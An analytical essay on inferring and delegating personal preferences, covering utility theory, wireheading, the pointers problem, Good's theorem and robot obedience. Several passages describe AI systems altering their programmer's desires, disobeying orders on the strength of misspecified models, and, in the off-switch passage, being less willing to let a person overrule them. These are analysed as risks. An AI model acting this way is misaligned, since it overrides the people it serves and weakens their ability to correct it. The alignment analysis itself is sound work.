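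Of those who found the best bag on their first attempt, 31.2% missed it on their second, so probably many of them hadn't known they'd found it. With so few people and problems, the percentages are rough. In an earlier study, 124 people attempted the same problems, and their success also fell as this measure of difficulty rose.

Experiments on choices between juices or snacks don't test this ability. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* (2023) notes that people and monkeys make such choices within hundreds of milliseconds, even when the items have similar values. Buying a house or planning for retirement is more like filling the bag, because it involves many combinations of considerations.

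An evaluator could search for the best bag on a person's behalf, and the person could check part of its work. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (2024), people in a brain scanner had to say whether any permitted set of items reached a target value. A single suitable set proves that the answer is yes, and anyone can check that set by addition, but proving that the answer is no may take far longer. Maya could therefore confirm that the evaluator's bag was better than hers but might have no practical way to confirm it was the best.

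Murawski and Bossaerts draw the stronger conclusion that if finding the best option is an intractable problem, the preferences behind it are "effectively incomplete". This seems wrong for their own experiment. Preferences are complete if a person can rank any two options, and the participants could rank any two bags by comparing the totals on the screen, even though they couldn't find the best bag. The claim is more plausible for choices between menus. If Maya could fill her bag for free at one of two shops, she would need to know the best bag available at each to say which shop she preferred, so she might be unable to rank even two options.

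### What purchases reveal

Murawski and Bossaerts knew what their participants were trying to maximise because they had set the values themselves. An economist who sees only what people buy does not know this. In *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) proved that limits on computing leave no trace in what consumers choose. If any utility function fits a consumer's choices, so does one that is easy to maximise. According to their shorter note *Complexity and economics* (2011), that function is easy to maximise on every possible budget.

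This doesn't show that shoppers find what they most want. A record of purchases is compatible with many utility functions, and the theorem guarantees only that one of them is easy, while the shopper's own may be hard. Suppose the three items from the knapsack example cost £6, £5 and £5, and Maya has £10. She would get more from the two cheaper items together, but she overlooks that combination and buys the £6 one. An economist can describe her purchase accurately by saying that she prefers the £6 item. An evaluator that learned her utility function from her receipts would keep repeating her mistake.

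Other economists expect the limits to affect what people do. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021), in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, show that the shopper's problem is NP-hard when goods can't be divided, and doubt that a human could solve it optimally. They suggest that households may copy one another's choices or use mental accounting, dividing their money into separate budgets for categories such as food and holidays. Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues, in *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods*, describe markets where people with the same preferences buy different things because they put different amounts of effort into the problem. In such a market, differences in what people buy would be poor evidence of differences in taste.

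Camara (2023), in *Tractable Choice*, accepts the theorem as showing that economists must be careful when they translate results from computer science, but argues that computational models can still help to explain behaviour. These positions are compatible because the theorem concerns only what an observer can infer from choices alone. An observer who also knows what a person is aiming at, as Murawski and Bossaerts did, can clearly see the person's computational limits.

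### Utility functions that no program can compute

A faster computer would help with the knapsack, but no computer, however fast, could evaluate some utility functions. A function is computable if some program can work out its value to any precision we ask for and then stop. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that requiring a person's utility function to be computable, on the grounds that her brain has to use it, excludes some simple preferences.

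His example is a button that is worth 10 if it is pressed on any day and −10 if it is never pressed. We can write a possible history of the world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day. If a program outputs −10 after reading a thousand zeros, it will also output −10 for a history in which the press comes on day 1,001, where the right answer is 10. If it keeps reading in case a press comes later, it will never stop on the string of all zeros. So no program can compute this function.

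Demski's solution is to attach utility to events instead of complete histories. He takes the idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. An event can be anything the agent is able to think about, such as "I never press the button", and a person can value it without having a value for every history in which it happens. The values only have to fit together. If an event E can happen with or without A, then

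U(E) = [P(E and A) × U(E and A) + P(E and not A) × U(E and not A)] / P(E)

An agent of this kind needs only expectations that it can update. Say it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press has fallen to 1/3 and its expected utility to about −3.3. After two days they are 1/5 and −6. A schoolchild could do these sums, although no computer could evaluate the function on complete histories. (The agent would in fact press the button immediately, since that is worth 10 for certain.)

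A reviewer in the comments under Demski's post doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and also that switching to events makes them manageable. In the reviewer's counterexample, the world contains a randomly chosen computer program, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can easily simulate any particular day. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually halts, which provably no program can compute, so the expectations are as uncomputable as the utility function.

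Another commenter thought that Demski had described the world badly. An agent that cares only about the button needs just two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed", and a table with two entries is trivial to compute. The difficulty remains, however, because no program can always tell which outcome a history belongs to. A third commenter accepted uncomputable utility functions because a brain may only approximate what its owner wants.

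If that is right, any idealised evaluator that someone could build would also only approximate it. In some versions of the button problem, even an evaluator with unlimited powers would have no answer. If waiting brings a small bonus each day, then pressing tomorrow is always better than pressing today, so no day is best, yet never pressing is the worst option. Demski concedes that an agent of the kind he favours could put off pressing for ever while coherently believing that it would eventually press. These puzzles need an endless future, so they hardly affect what someone should do about her own finite life, though they could matter to somebody who wants humanity never to die out.

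### Why a badly informed animal should enjoy food

A brain's limits may also affect what its owner cares about. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, so it is puzzling that people want food for its own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that an animal which fully understood its world would do best if it cared only about leaving descendants. They explain the desire for food as a correction for what the animal doesn't know.

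In their model, an animal can accept an option, such as eating something, or reject it. It succeeds, which might mean surviving long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It sees only a signal about each probability, and it turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. Success has a utility of 1, and eating has a utility of y in itself. The animal eats when

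y + its estimate of p > its estimate of q

If the two options are, on average, equally good whenever the animal's estimates of them are equal, the best value of y is 0, and the animal eats only for the sake of success. If eating tends to be the better option in those cases, natural selection favours a positive y, which is a liking for food itself.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal sees it exactly. q is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about q is a random number between 0 and 1, which it takes at face value. It therefore tends to overrate going without food. With no taste for food, it succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste, y = 1/3, raises its success rate to about 52.5%. An animal that knew q would eat whenever p was above 1/3 and succeed about 55.6% of the time.

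The best y corrects the animal's errors in close cases, so it needn't match how valuable food is on average. Even a very valuable thing needs no utility of its own if the animal understands what that thing leads to. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people have such strong urges to blink and cough because they are unlikely to have reliable information that they should hold back.

The same reasoning could explain why a salad is less appealing next to a grilling steak. Early humans could learn how dangerous hunting was in a particular season, but they could learn little from years of plenty about whether a famine was coming. Their judgement was therefore more trustworthy about whether to hunt than about whether to eat a steak in front of them. Suppose eating a steak adds 2 units of utility, and passing up one in plain sight subtracts 3. Eating the steak on the table is then worth 5 units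 more than leaving it, while a steak that someone would have to hunt adds only 2 to the case for setting out. On this account, an unchosen option's effect on a person's choice may be part of what she wants, even though it can look like interference, as it did with the box of raisins.

The model shows how such tastes could have been useful, but this isn't evidence that they evolved for that reason. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule for interpreting every signal is unrealistic. Their argument depends only on the weaker assumption that brains process information too coarsely for the variety of situations they meet, which is hard to dispute.

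If they are right, giving a person better information while leaving her tastes alone can have odd results. If an evaluator tells the animal in the example the true value of q but leaves its taste for food, the animal will eat whenever p + 1/3 is greater than 1/3, which is almost always, and its success rate will drop from 52.5% to 50%. Removing the taste as well would raise the rate to 55.6%. But Maya enjoys food for its own sake, whatever the origin of that enjoyment, and an evaluator that removed it would be judging her choices by the number of her descendants, which she may not care about at all.

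## Whether utility depends on the mind or on the world

Maya's enjoyment of food is a state of her mind, while the number of her descendants is a fact about the world. A utility function could depend on either. Some people argue that she can only care about her own states of mind, because her mind does all the evaluating. If so, an evaluator working for Maya need only predict how each option would feel to her. Otherwise, an evaluator that made her feel as good as possible could still get her preferences badly wrong.

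### Where the calculation happens and what goes into it

A perception-determined utility function depends only on the signals a mind receives. Pleasure minus pain is an example, but the number of living humans is not, because it depends on the world beyond those signals. Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) presents and then attacks an argument that people can only have utility functions of this kind. The argument goes that the world affects Maya's decisions only through her mind, so if her mind were in exactly the same state in Leeds and in a perfect simulation of Leeds, she would decide the same way in both. It concludes that what she evaluates must also be a state of mind, and that she can compare two options only by the experiences she expects from them.

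If someone says she would die to save others, people who accept the argument reply that she must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life. De Blanc thought this psychologically unrealistic. He suspected that brains count pain and joy with something like tally marks, which can't reach very high totals, though he had no good reference for this.

His main objection is that the argument makes a logical mistake, confusing the mind that does the calculation with the future mind that appears inside it. To find the expected utility of a plan, Maya has to imagine the futures that might follow from it and rate each one in her mind. But each imagined future contains more than an imagined Maya, and she can base her rating on anything in it.

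Suppose Maya is deciding whether to leave her savings to Leo, her oldest friend, in her will. She will be dead by the time the will takes effect, so she won't experience either outcome, but she can still prefer the one where Leo gets the money. The axioms of expected utility allow this preference.

De Blanc was attacking the claim that utility functions *must* be determined by perception. One commenter objected that no one can refute a domain, the set of things a function applies to. A creature could care only about how many paper clips it seemed to see, and its utility function would be coherent. That is true, but it shows only that utility functions can be determined by perception. Once the claim that they must be fails, we have to find out what people care about by looking at people.

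### Two pills and a machine

Another commenter on de Blanc's post proposed a test. Leo is dying, and Maya can choose one of two pills. If Leo takes pill A, he recovers, but it makes him release a chemical that leaves Maya convinced for life that he died. If Maya takes pill B, Leo dies, but she will always believe that he recovered and moved far away, and she will occasionally hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him. Pill B gives her the better experiences. The commenter expected nearly everybody to choose pill A, and this seems right.

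A defender of perception-determined utility could say that Maya chooses pill A to avoid feeling guilty. One comment similarly suggested that people who would die for others enjoy thinking of themselves as that sort of person. But the guilt would last only the few seconds until she swallowed pill B, whereas pill A brings years of grief. If only feelings counted, she should choose pill B. It's also hard to see why she would feel guilty unless she already cared whether Leo lived.

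The best-known test of this kind comes from Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), which imagines a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing that everything was real. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of doing so.

In experiments, people's answers depend on whether the person in the scenario starts inside or outside the machine. de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When the question gave no details of the life outside, roughly half chose to stay. He attributes the usual refusal to enter the machine to status quo bias, the tendency to favour one's current situation, and concludes that this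 refusal isn't evidence that people value being in touch with reality. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove this bias and other distractions. When he asked about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version.

So the refusals probably exaggerate how much people value reality, but they don't show that people value only experiences. In de Brigard's version the bias favours staying, and about half the participants still chose to leave, although some may have been curious or hoped for a better life. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, also points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But these people know they are in a virtual world, and the people they meet there are often real, so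 they haven't accepted the deception that makes Nozick's machine unattractive.

Nozick later gave an example without a machine. A man is happy because he believes that critics admire his work, that his wife is faithful and that his children love him, but they are all pretending, and he never finds out. Few parents would want such a life for their child, however pleasant it felt. Nobody who makes this judgement has to give up a familiar life, so status quo bias can't easily explain it. Nozick argues that the man wants his children's love itself, and takes pleasure in it because he believes it is real.

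### Using perceptions as evidence

One commenter raised a more technical objection to de Blanc's argument. An agent gets all its information about the world from its senses, apart from whatever it was born with, so it must reconstruct the world from its perceptions before it can apply a utility function to it. The whole procedure starts with perceptions and ends with a number, which makes any utility function that the agent can actually calculate perception-determined.

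The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because perceptions may only be a person's evidence about what she wants to change, and not the thing she wants to change. A nurse may know a patient's temperature only from a thermometer and base every decision about the fever on its readings. She still wouldn't put the thermometer in cold water to lower the readings, because she wants the fever to go down.

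Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned this distinction into mathematics. His agent first uses its history of actions and observations, h, to infer a model of its surroundings. The model gives a probability for each possible hidden history of the world, z, and the agent calculates

u(h) = the sum, over every z, of P(z given h) × u(h, z)

The result depends on h, as the commenter said it must. But the agent rates what it believes is happening in the world, and its observations matter because they affect those beliefs. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but infers are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He wants them to be happy, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about them.

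The two kinds of agent behave differently if they can tamper with their own senses. The computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. An agent that wants to observe high rewards will use the box to observe the maximum reward all the time. Hibbard showed that, in a simple artificial world, an agent with his kind of utility function would not use the box.

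A simplified version of his example shows why. A hidden switch has two positions. A known rule predicts each position from the previous one, but 1% of the time it fails and the switch ends up in the opposite position. The agent scores a point whenever it guesses the position correctly. If it uses the box, it can no longer detect when the rule fails, and after n steps its chance of guessing correctly is (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2. That is about 68% after 50 steps and 57% after 100. The agent can foresee this, so it does not use the box.

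Hibbard gave worked examples rather than a proof covering every such agent. He also noted that if the rule never failed, an agent that had learned it would have no more reason to make observations. But the examples are enough to answer the commenter, because they show an agent that has only its perceptions to rely on and still doesn't want to improve them when doing so would make the world worse.

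### True and believed utility

An agent that cares about the world can still choose badly if it follows the wrong rule. *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010) describes an agent that can make itself believe falsely that things are good. Suppose Leo is in constant pain, and Maya can afford either a treatment that would halve his pain or a hypnotist who could convince her that he is cured while his pain stays the same. She gives a utility of 10 to a real cure, 7 to halving his pain, and 2 to no change.

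| Option | True utility | Utility Maya would later believe in |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 7 | 7 |
| Hypnotist | 2 | 10 |

Maya goes to the hypnotist if she chooses the option she expects to rate highest afterwards. She pays for the treatment if she instead applies her present utility function to what she now expects to happen to Leo. All the numbers in the table come from the same function, so the fault lies in the rule for choosing. The problem remains even if the hypnotist might fail. If he succeeds with probability q, and she otherwise knows the truth, the average rating she expects to give afterwards is 10q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 8q. This is higher than the treatment's 7 whenever q is above 62.5%, although the true utility of going to him is 2 whatever q is.

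One commenter replied that a rational agent could never discover such an option, because it would have to infer both that the option leads to a utility of 2 and that it leads to 10. Another answered that the agent only has to infer that the utility will be 2 and that the agent will later *believe* it is 10. People do this when they set their clocks ten minutes fast. They know the correct time when they change the clock, but expect to be fooled the next morning.

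Another comment on JGWeissman's post raised a difficulty specific to humans. Happiness may be part of what people want, but it is also a fallible sign that they are getting other things they want. A drug might be the best way to provide happiness if nothing else counts, but if happiness is only a sign, much harmless entertainment seems to produce it without giving people what they want. People needn't choose between these views. Maya's utility function could give some weight to enjoying a film and some to Leo's health, so her enjoyment would count even though the film's story is fictional.

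A related fault appears when an agent can change its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls an agent "hedonistic" if it rates the future by the utility function it will have then. Such an agent can do well by adopting a function that is easy to satisfy. An agent that rates the future by its present function doesn't have this reason to change it.

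### A fixed question

Yudkowsky had earlier described this kind of fault in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), using two imaginary calculators. Someone presses 2, + and 3 on each. One calculator works out what 2 + 3 is, and the other works out what it will itself display. If the first displays 6, it has made a mistake, but any number the second displays is correct because the second displayed it.

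The claim that "what I prefer is whatever my brain comes up with" treats a person as the second calculator. Nesov's objection to equating preference with choice applies here too, since the claim implies that even a choice Maya made because of a blow to the head couldn't be a mistake. The claim also misdescribes how she decides, which is by thinking about light, noise and rent. She could instead try to predict which flat she will choose, as a friend might, but that wouldn't help her choose.

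Replacing Maya's brain with a better-informed evaluator doesn't solve the problem if her preference is by definition whatever the evaluator says. Any answer it gave would then be correct, so better information couldn't make it more accurate. The evaluator needs a question to answer, such as which flat would let her sleep and give her enough light, and its information is useful because it helps to answer that question.

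Yudkowsky's practical worry was that an AI designed to do what its programmer wants might change what the programmer wants. In his example, the AI gives a future a value of 20 if the programmer weakly wants X and has 20 units of it, and a value of 60 if he strongly wants Y and has 30 units of it. If X is scarce and Y is iron atoms, the AI does best by altering the programmer until he strongly wants iron. Yudkowsky argued that we would reject this, so we can't be judging futures simply by whether our future wants are satisfied.

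One commenter objected that people do change their desires to make them easier to satisfy, for example by taking up an ascetic philosophy, and that many might take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. But someone who took the pill would probably do so because she already wanted to be healthy, so she would be judging the change by her current desires. Another commenter suggested defining the programmer's values by what happened before the AI started running. That would remove the AI's incentive to alter him, though it would still have to work out what his values were.

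A fixed question can allow for a change of mind. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the same post, imagined that Mary values only her own pleasure but that certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's. He asked whether her question was about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that it includes both her present view and the way she responds to arguments. He considered it acceptable for her to change by learning a fact but not by being drugged, and acknowledged that this distinction was itself a moral judgement.

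On Yudkowsky's account, Maya's brain can store her question and still answer it wrongly. Her brain may be the only place to find out what she cares about, yet it may be unable to report this. Yudkowsky compared it to a calculator that can't print out the question wired into its own circuits. An outside evaluator would then have to read the question from her brain, which expresses it in its own concepts.

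### Finding the friend in the physics

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argued that the concepts in people's preferences are a serious obstacle. Suppose Maya wants Leo to be happy, and an evaluator has a physical description of every particle in the world. The description has no entry for "Leo" or "happy". In Maya's picture of the world, Leo's happiness is what statisticians call a latent variable, something she never observes directly but infers from his smile, his voice and what he tells her. The evaluator has to work out which pattern of particles, if any, her idea corresponds to.

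The evaluator can't use Maya's estimate of Leo's happiness, because the hypnotist could raise that estimate. It can't use Leo's smile either, since he might be smiling through pain. Maya wants Leo to *be* happy, and her concept of happiness may not specify exactly what that involves. He might be cheerful most of the day and yet think, whenever anyone asks, that he has wasted his life. If Maya has always assumed that cheerfulness and satisfaction go together, the evaluator can't tell from her concept which one to promote.

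If Maya's grandmother wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy and there are no ghosts, no physical fact could satisfy her wish. Wentworth concluded that an evaluator must either use the person's own model of the world and inherit her errors, or use a better model that may not include the things she cares about.

Asking a person about their preferences can also mislead an AI. Wentworth imagined an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In some of these worlds a genocide is taking place, but he notices it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. From his rankings, the AI may learn that he prefers genocides to go unreported. It could ask him to rank its possible actions instead, but then he would have to predict their consequences, and some might involve concepts he lacks, as genetic engineering would have for someone before modern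 times.

Watching Maya's choices doesn't help much either, because people care about things they can't affect. She may hope that a classmate who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere, though nothing she does will affect this. A finite brain can have such a wish because it never needs to add up the value of the whole world. If her utility is f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ), with a term for each person's happiness, and a decision affects only the third person, she only has to compare the values of f(X₃). The other terms are still part of her utility function, but her choices reveal nothing about them because they are the same for every option.

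An evaluator could avoid the problem by defining Maya's utility in terms of her perceptions, since the possible signals to her senses stay the same however our theories of the world change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered this option for artificial agents and rejected it, because their designers want to change the world and any reward signal is only a stand-in for that. He proposed translating the utility function from the old model of the world into the new one, by looking for the translation that best preserves how actions lead from one state to another and what the agent sees in each state.

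De Blanc tried his method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor four squares long and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best translation his program found, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, and the middle square matched each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about one half. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computing for large models. The corridor is also an easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached an end. Since the method always matches each new state to some mixture of old ones, it would apparently find a match for the ghosts too.

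One reviewer of Wentworth's post proposed treating the person as still learning. On this approach, Maya starts with a loose picture that allows Leo to be happy or unhappy but leaves open how happiness works. Any more detailed theory she might come to believe must include a rule that translates its states into her loose picture. If the theory has a thousand variables for Leo's brain, for example, the rule determines which combinations count as happy. Her utility for any state in the detailed theory is then her utility for its translation. This gives her preferences a definite meaning in worlds she has never imagined.

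The drawback is that the loose picture can never change, so it must leave enough open to fit whatever turns out to be true. The reviewer also acknowledged that some theories might be impossible to tell apart by observation. If two theories agreed about everything Leo did and said but disagreed about when he was happy, it wouldn't be clear what the evaluator should do.

The problem is probably manageable for many ordinary things. Wentworth noted that trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that studying one helps to predict others, so even an alien could recognise what the word refers to. Happiness is probably somewhere between trees and ghosts. Maya might already trust a psychiatrist to judge better than she can whether Leo is depressed, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory, and she could trust an evaluator in the same way. But if the evaluator asked whether she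 wanted Leo to be cheerful or satisfied with his life, she might say she had never thought about it. Her answer would then be at least partly a new preference.

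## When it pays to let a better-informed agent decide

Suppose an evaluator has Maya's utility function exactly right and knows much more about the world than she does. The case for letting it decide is then about as strong as it can be, and it rests partly on a theorem. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before she chooses.

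Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains it with Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. One estimate of the horse's chances uses only the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another uses everything the bettor knows. If a probability is just a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both estimates are correct, so it isn't clear why the bettor should prefer the second. Good's answer was that using more evidence leads to better results on average. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a proof in the 1920s, published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

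### Why free information never lowers expected utility

Say Maya is ill and has to choose between two treatments. The risky one is worth 10 to her if she has the common form of the illness and 0 if she has the rare form. The safe one is worth 6 either way. She thinks there is a 0.7 probability that she has the common form, so the risky treatment has an expected utility of 7, and she chooses it.

Now suppose she can first take a free test with possible results e₁, e₂ and so on. If she chooses without the test, she has to pick one treatment a for every result:

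value of choosing now = the maximum, over every a, of [the sum, over every k, of P(eₖ) × EU(a given eₖ)]

If she waits, she can pick a different treatment for each result:

value of choosing later = the sum, over every k, of P(eₖ) × [the maximum, over every a, of EU(a given eₖ)]

The first is the maximum of an average and the second is an average of maxima. The second can't be smaller, because whatever treatment Maya would pick now is still available after the test. Given any particular result, the best treatment is at least as good as the one she would have picked now, so the same is true on average. The two values are equal only if one treatment is at least as good as the other after every possible result, so that she never needs to change her choice.

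If the test is right 80% of the time for both forms, it will point to the common form with probability 0.62. Her probability for that form then rises to about 0.90, and she takes the risky treatment. If the test points to the other form, her probability for the common form falls to about 0.37. The risky treatment then has an expected utility of only 3.7, so she takes the safe one. Her overall expected utility with the test is 7.88. A test that is right only 60% of the time would not help her, because she would take the risky treatment whatever the result.

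An omniscient delegate is like a perfect test. It picks the risky treatment for the common form and the safe one for the rare form, so Maya's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Its choice also can't turn out worse for her than her own, since it always picks what her function ranks highest in the actual circumstances. The 80% test can leave her worse off, because it will sometimes wrongly indicate the rare form, and she will then get 6 instead of 10.

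### What the proof assumes

The delegate has to use Maya's own utility function, and its help must take none of her money, time or effort. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that getting the information must not change what it is about. His example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When they need it, Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, and Costello says he lit it a little while ago to check. Maya must also expect to use the information well. If she knew that she would choose the worse treatment whatever the test result, she would be right to refuse the test.

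Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but can find out who the villain is before choosing. Finding out would spoil the novel, so she prefers to choose uninformed. Delegating the choice avoids this problem, because a friend who has read the novel can pick it for her without revealing the villain. It also avoids the problem of a person misusing the information, as long as the delegate wouldn't misuse it.

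Delegation doesn't help in another of Schwarz's cases, where the options depend on a prediction about whether the person will look for information. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected Maya to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she didn't. The other box is empty, and Maya thinks the two predictions equally likely. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If she looks, she becomes confident that the predictor expected it and takes the black box, which by her present estimate is worth only 50 cents. So she shouldn't look, even though the weather has nothing to do with the boxes. In a more ordinary version, a landlord would offer Maya a discount unless he expected her to send a professional negotiator.

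The proof also depends on precise probabilities and utilities. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given plausible theories of how such people should decide. If Maya's preferences have the gaps that cousin_it described, so that only a set of utility functions can represent them, she may have no guarantee that free information is worth having.

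### Advice and divided knowledge

Good's theorem compares choosing with information and choosing without it, so it doesn't by itself favour one chooser over another. If the delegate told Maya which form of the illness she had, she could get the 8.8 by choosing for herself. Delegating beats taking advice only when the advice would take her time or effort to use, or when she couldn't use it at all. This is often the case, since the relevant facts may fill a thousand pages of medical research, or the choice may be a large knapsack problem that she couldn't solve even if she knew every value and weight.

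The delegate also has to know everything relevant that Maya knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove that when two agents want the same thing, an agent who knows everything the other knows can make the whole decision without loss. This may fail when each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Running new code is worth −5 on the old system, which it crashes, and 5 on the new one. Doing nothing is worth 0.

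If the person makes every decision, she approves the code only on the new system, for an average of 1. If the assistant decides alone, it runs only the old code, for an average of 0.5. The best arrangement is for the assistant to run old code without asking and to ask her about new code, which is worth 1.75. Doctors and patients are often in this position, since the doctor knows more about the illness and the patient knows more about how she would live with a scar.

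### When the delegate misreads her

Suppose there is a probability q that the delegate has misread Maya so badly that it picks the worse treatment every time. It then gives her the safe treatment for the common form and the risky one for the rare form, which is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2. If a misreading is equally likely whichever form she has, delegating is worth

(1 − q) × 8.8 + q × 4.2 = 8.8 − 4.6q

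This is more than the 7 she gets alone only while q is below 1.8/4.6, or about 0.39. She can put up with such an unreliable delegate because she knows so little about her illness. The better her own guess, the less misreading she can afford:

| Maya's probability for the common form | Choosing alone | Perfect delegate | Delegate that misreads her | Delegating pays while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
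| 0.6 | 6 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.6 | 5.4 | 0.14 |

A milder misreading does less harm. If the delegate's only mistake is to think that Maya can't bear any risk, it always picks the safe treatment, which is worth 6. With her original probability of 0.7, Maya then does better by delegating if q is below about 0.64.

A simple error about someone's options can lead an evaluator to get her preferences exactly backwards. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that learn what a person wants while being wrong about her options. In the worst case, the robot mistakes her choice for the worst option available and infers the opposite of what she wants. Similarly, an evaluator that saw Maya rent the plain flat, without knowing that the sunny one was already taken, might conclude that she dislikes sunlight.

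She could protect herself by treating the delegate's choice as a recommendation. At q = 0.5, handing over the decision is worth 6.5, but the recommendation carries no information about her illness, so she can ignore it and get 7. By Good's theorem, hearing a free recommendation can't lower her expected utility if she knows how reliable it is and adjusts her probabilities correctly. Those conditions are hard for a finite brain to meet, and people who could meet them would have less need of a delegate.

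### Obeying orders and inferring preferences

Usually a delegate has to learn what a person wants from what she says and does, and the person makes mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when a robot in this position should follow her orders. In the model, the person knows what she wants and gives an order in each round, but the order isn't always the best one for her. An obedient robot carries it out anyway. An inferring robot treats all her orders so far as evidence of her preferences, and does whatever looks best given its current estimate.

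The person in the model gives each possible order with a probability proportional to exp(value/β), where β measures how error-prone she is. In most of the simulations, β was 2. With only two options, she would then order the better one about 62% of the time if it were better by 1, and about 95% of the time if it were better by 6.

Milli and her colleagues proved that a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders as well as possible does at least as well on average in every round as one that always obeys, provided it has the right model of the person. It ends up obeying every order only if the person never makes mistakes. Its advantage comes entirely from disobeying, since a robot that always obeys can't do better than the person's orders. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the inferring robot can eventually gain, though it learns more slowly because the orders are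 poorer evidence of what the person wants.

A wrong model of the person's preferences can reverse this result. In the simulations, the value of an action was a weighted sum of its features, and the person cared about ten of them. A robot still did better than an obedient one if its model included extra, irrelevant features, but it could do worse if its model left out features she cared about. In that case, it also disobeyed more than it should have. Suppose a robot's model of Maya's preferences includes rent and floor area but not noise. Each time she turns down a large, cheap flat above a bar, the robot attributes her refusal to carelessness, and it eventually rents one for her.

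To detect this, they suggest having the robot obey for a trial period while checking whether each order would be the best one under any preferences it can represent. If many orders fail this check, the robot's model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a ten-order trial improved performance when the robot's model was missing features and reduced it only slightly when nothing was missing. For now, they recommend designing robots to err on the side of obedience.

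Later work has mostly confirmed that the model of the person is the weak point. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrong assumptions about the kind of mistakes a person makes harmed a robot's inferences far more than the mistakes themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further off. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that even small errors in the model can lead to arbitrarily large errors about what the person wants. They also identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which errors about what the person wants grow at most in proportion to errors in the model. So more accurate models of people should usually make for better delegates.

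Maya might feel safer if she could stop the delegate. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) showed that a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off if it is unsure what she wants and she is fairly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when she reasons imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is somewhat unsure what she wants. But Milli and her colleagues found that robots tend to be overconfident when their model of what a person wants is missing features, so the delegate that understands Maya worst may be the least likely to let her overrule it.

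These results are theorems and mostly simulations, but there is now some evidence from real delegation. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and write instructions for an AI agent. The agent, which ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, then chose for them in 13 similar pairs. It matched the participants' own choices 74% of the time when it was given their earlier choices, 71% when it was given their instructions, and 65% when it was given no information about them.

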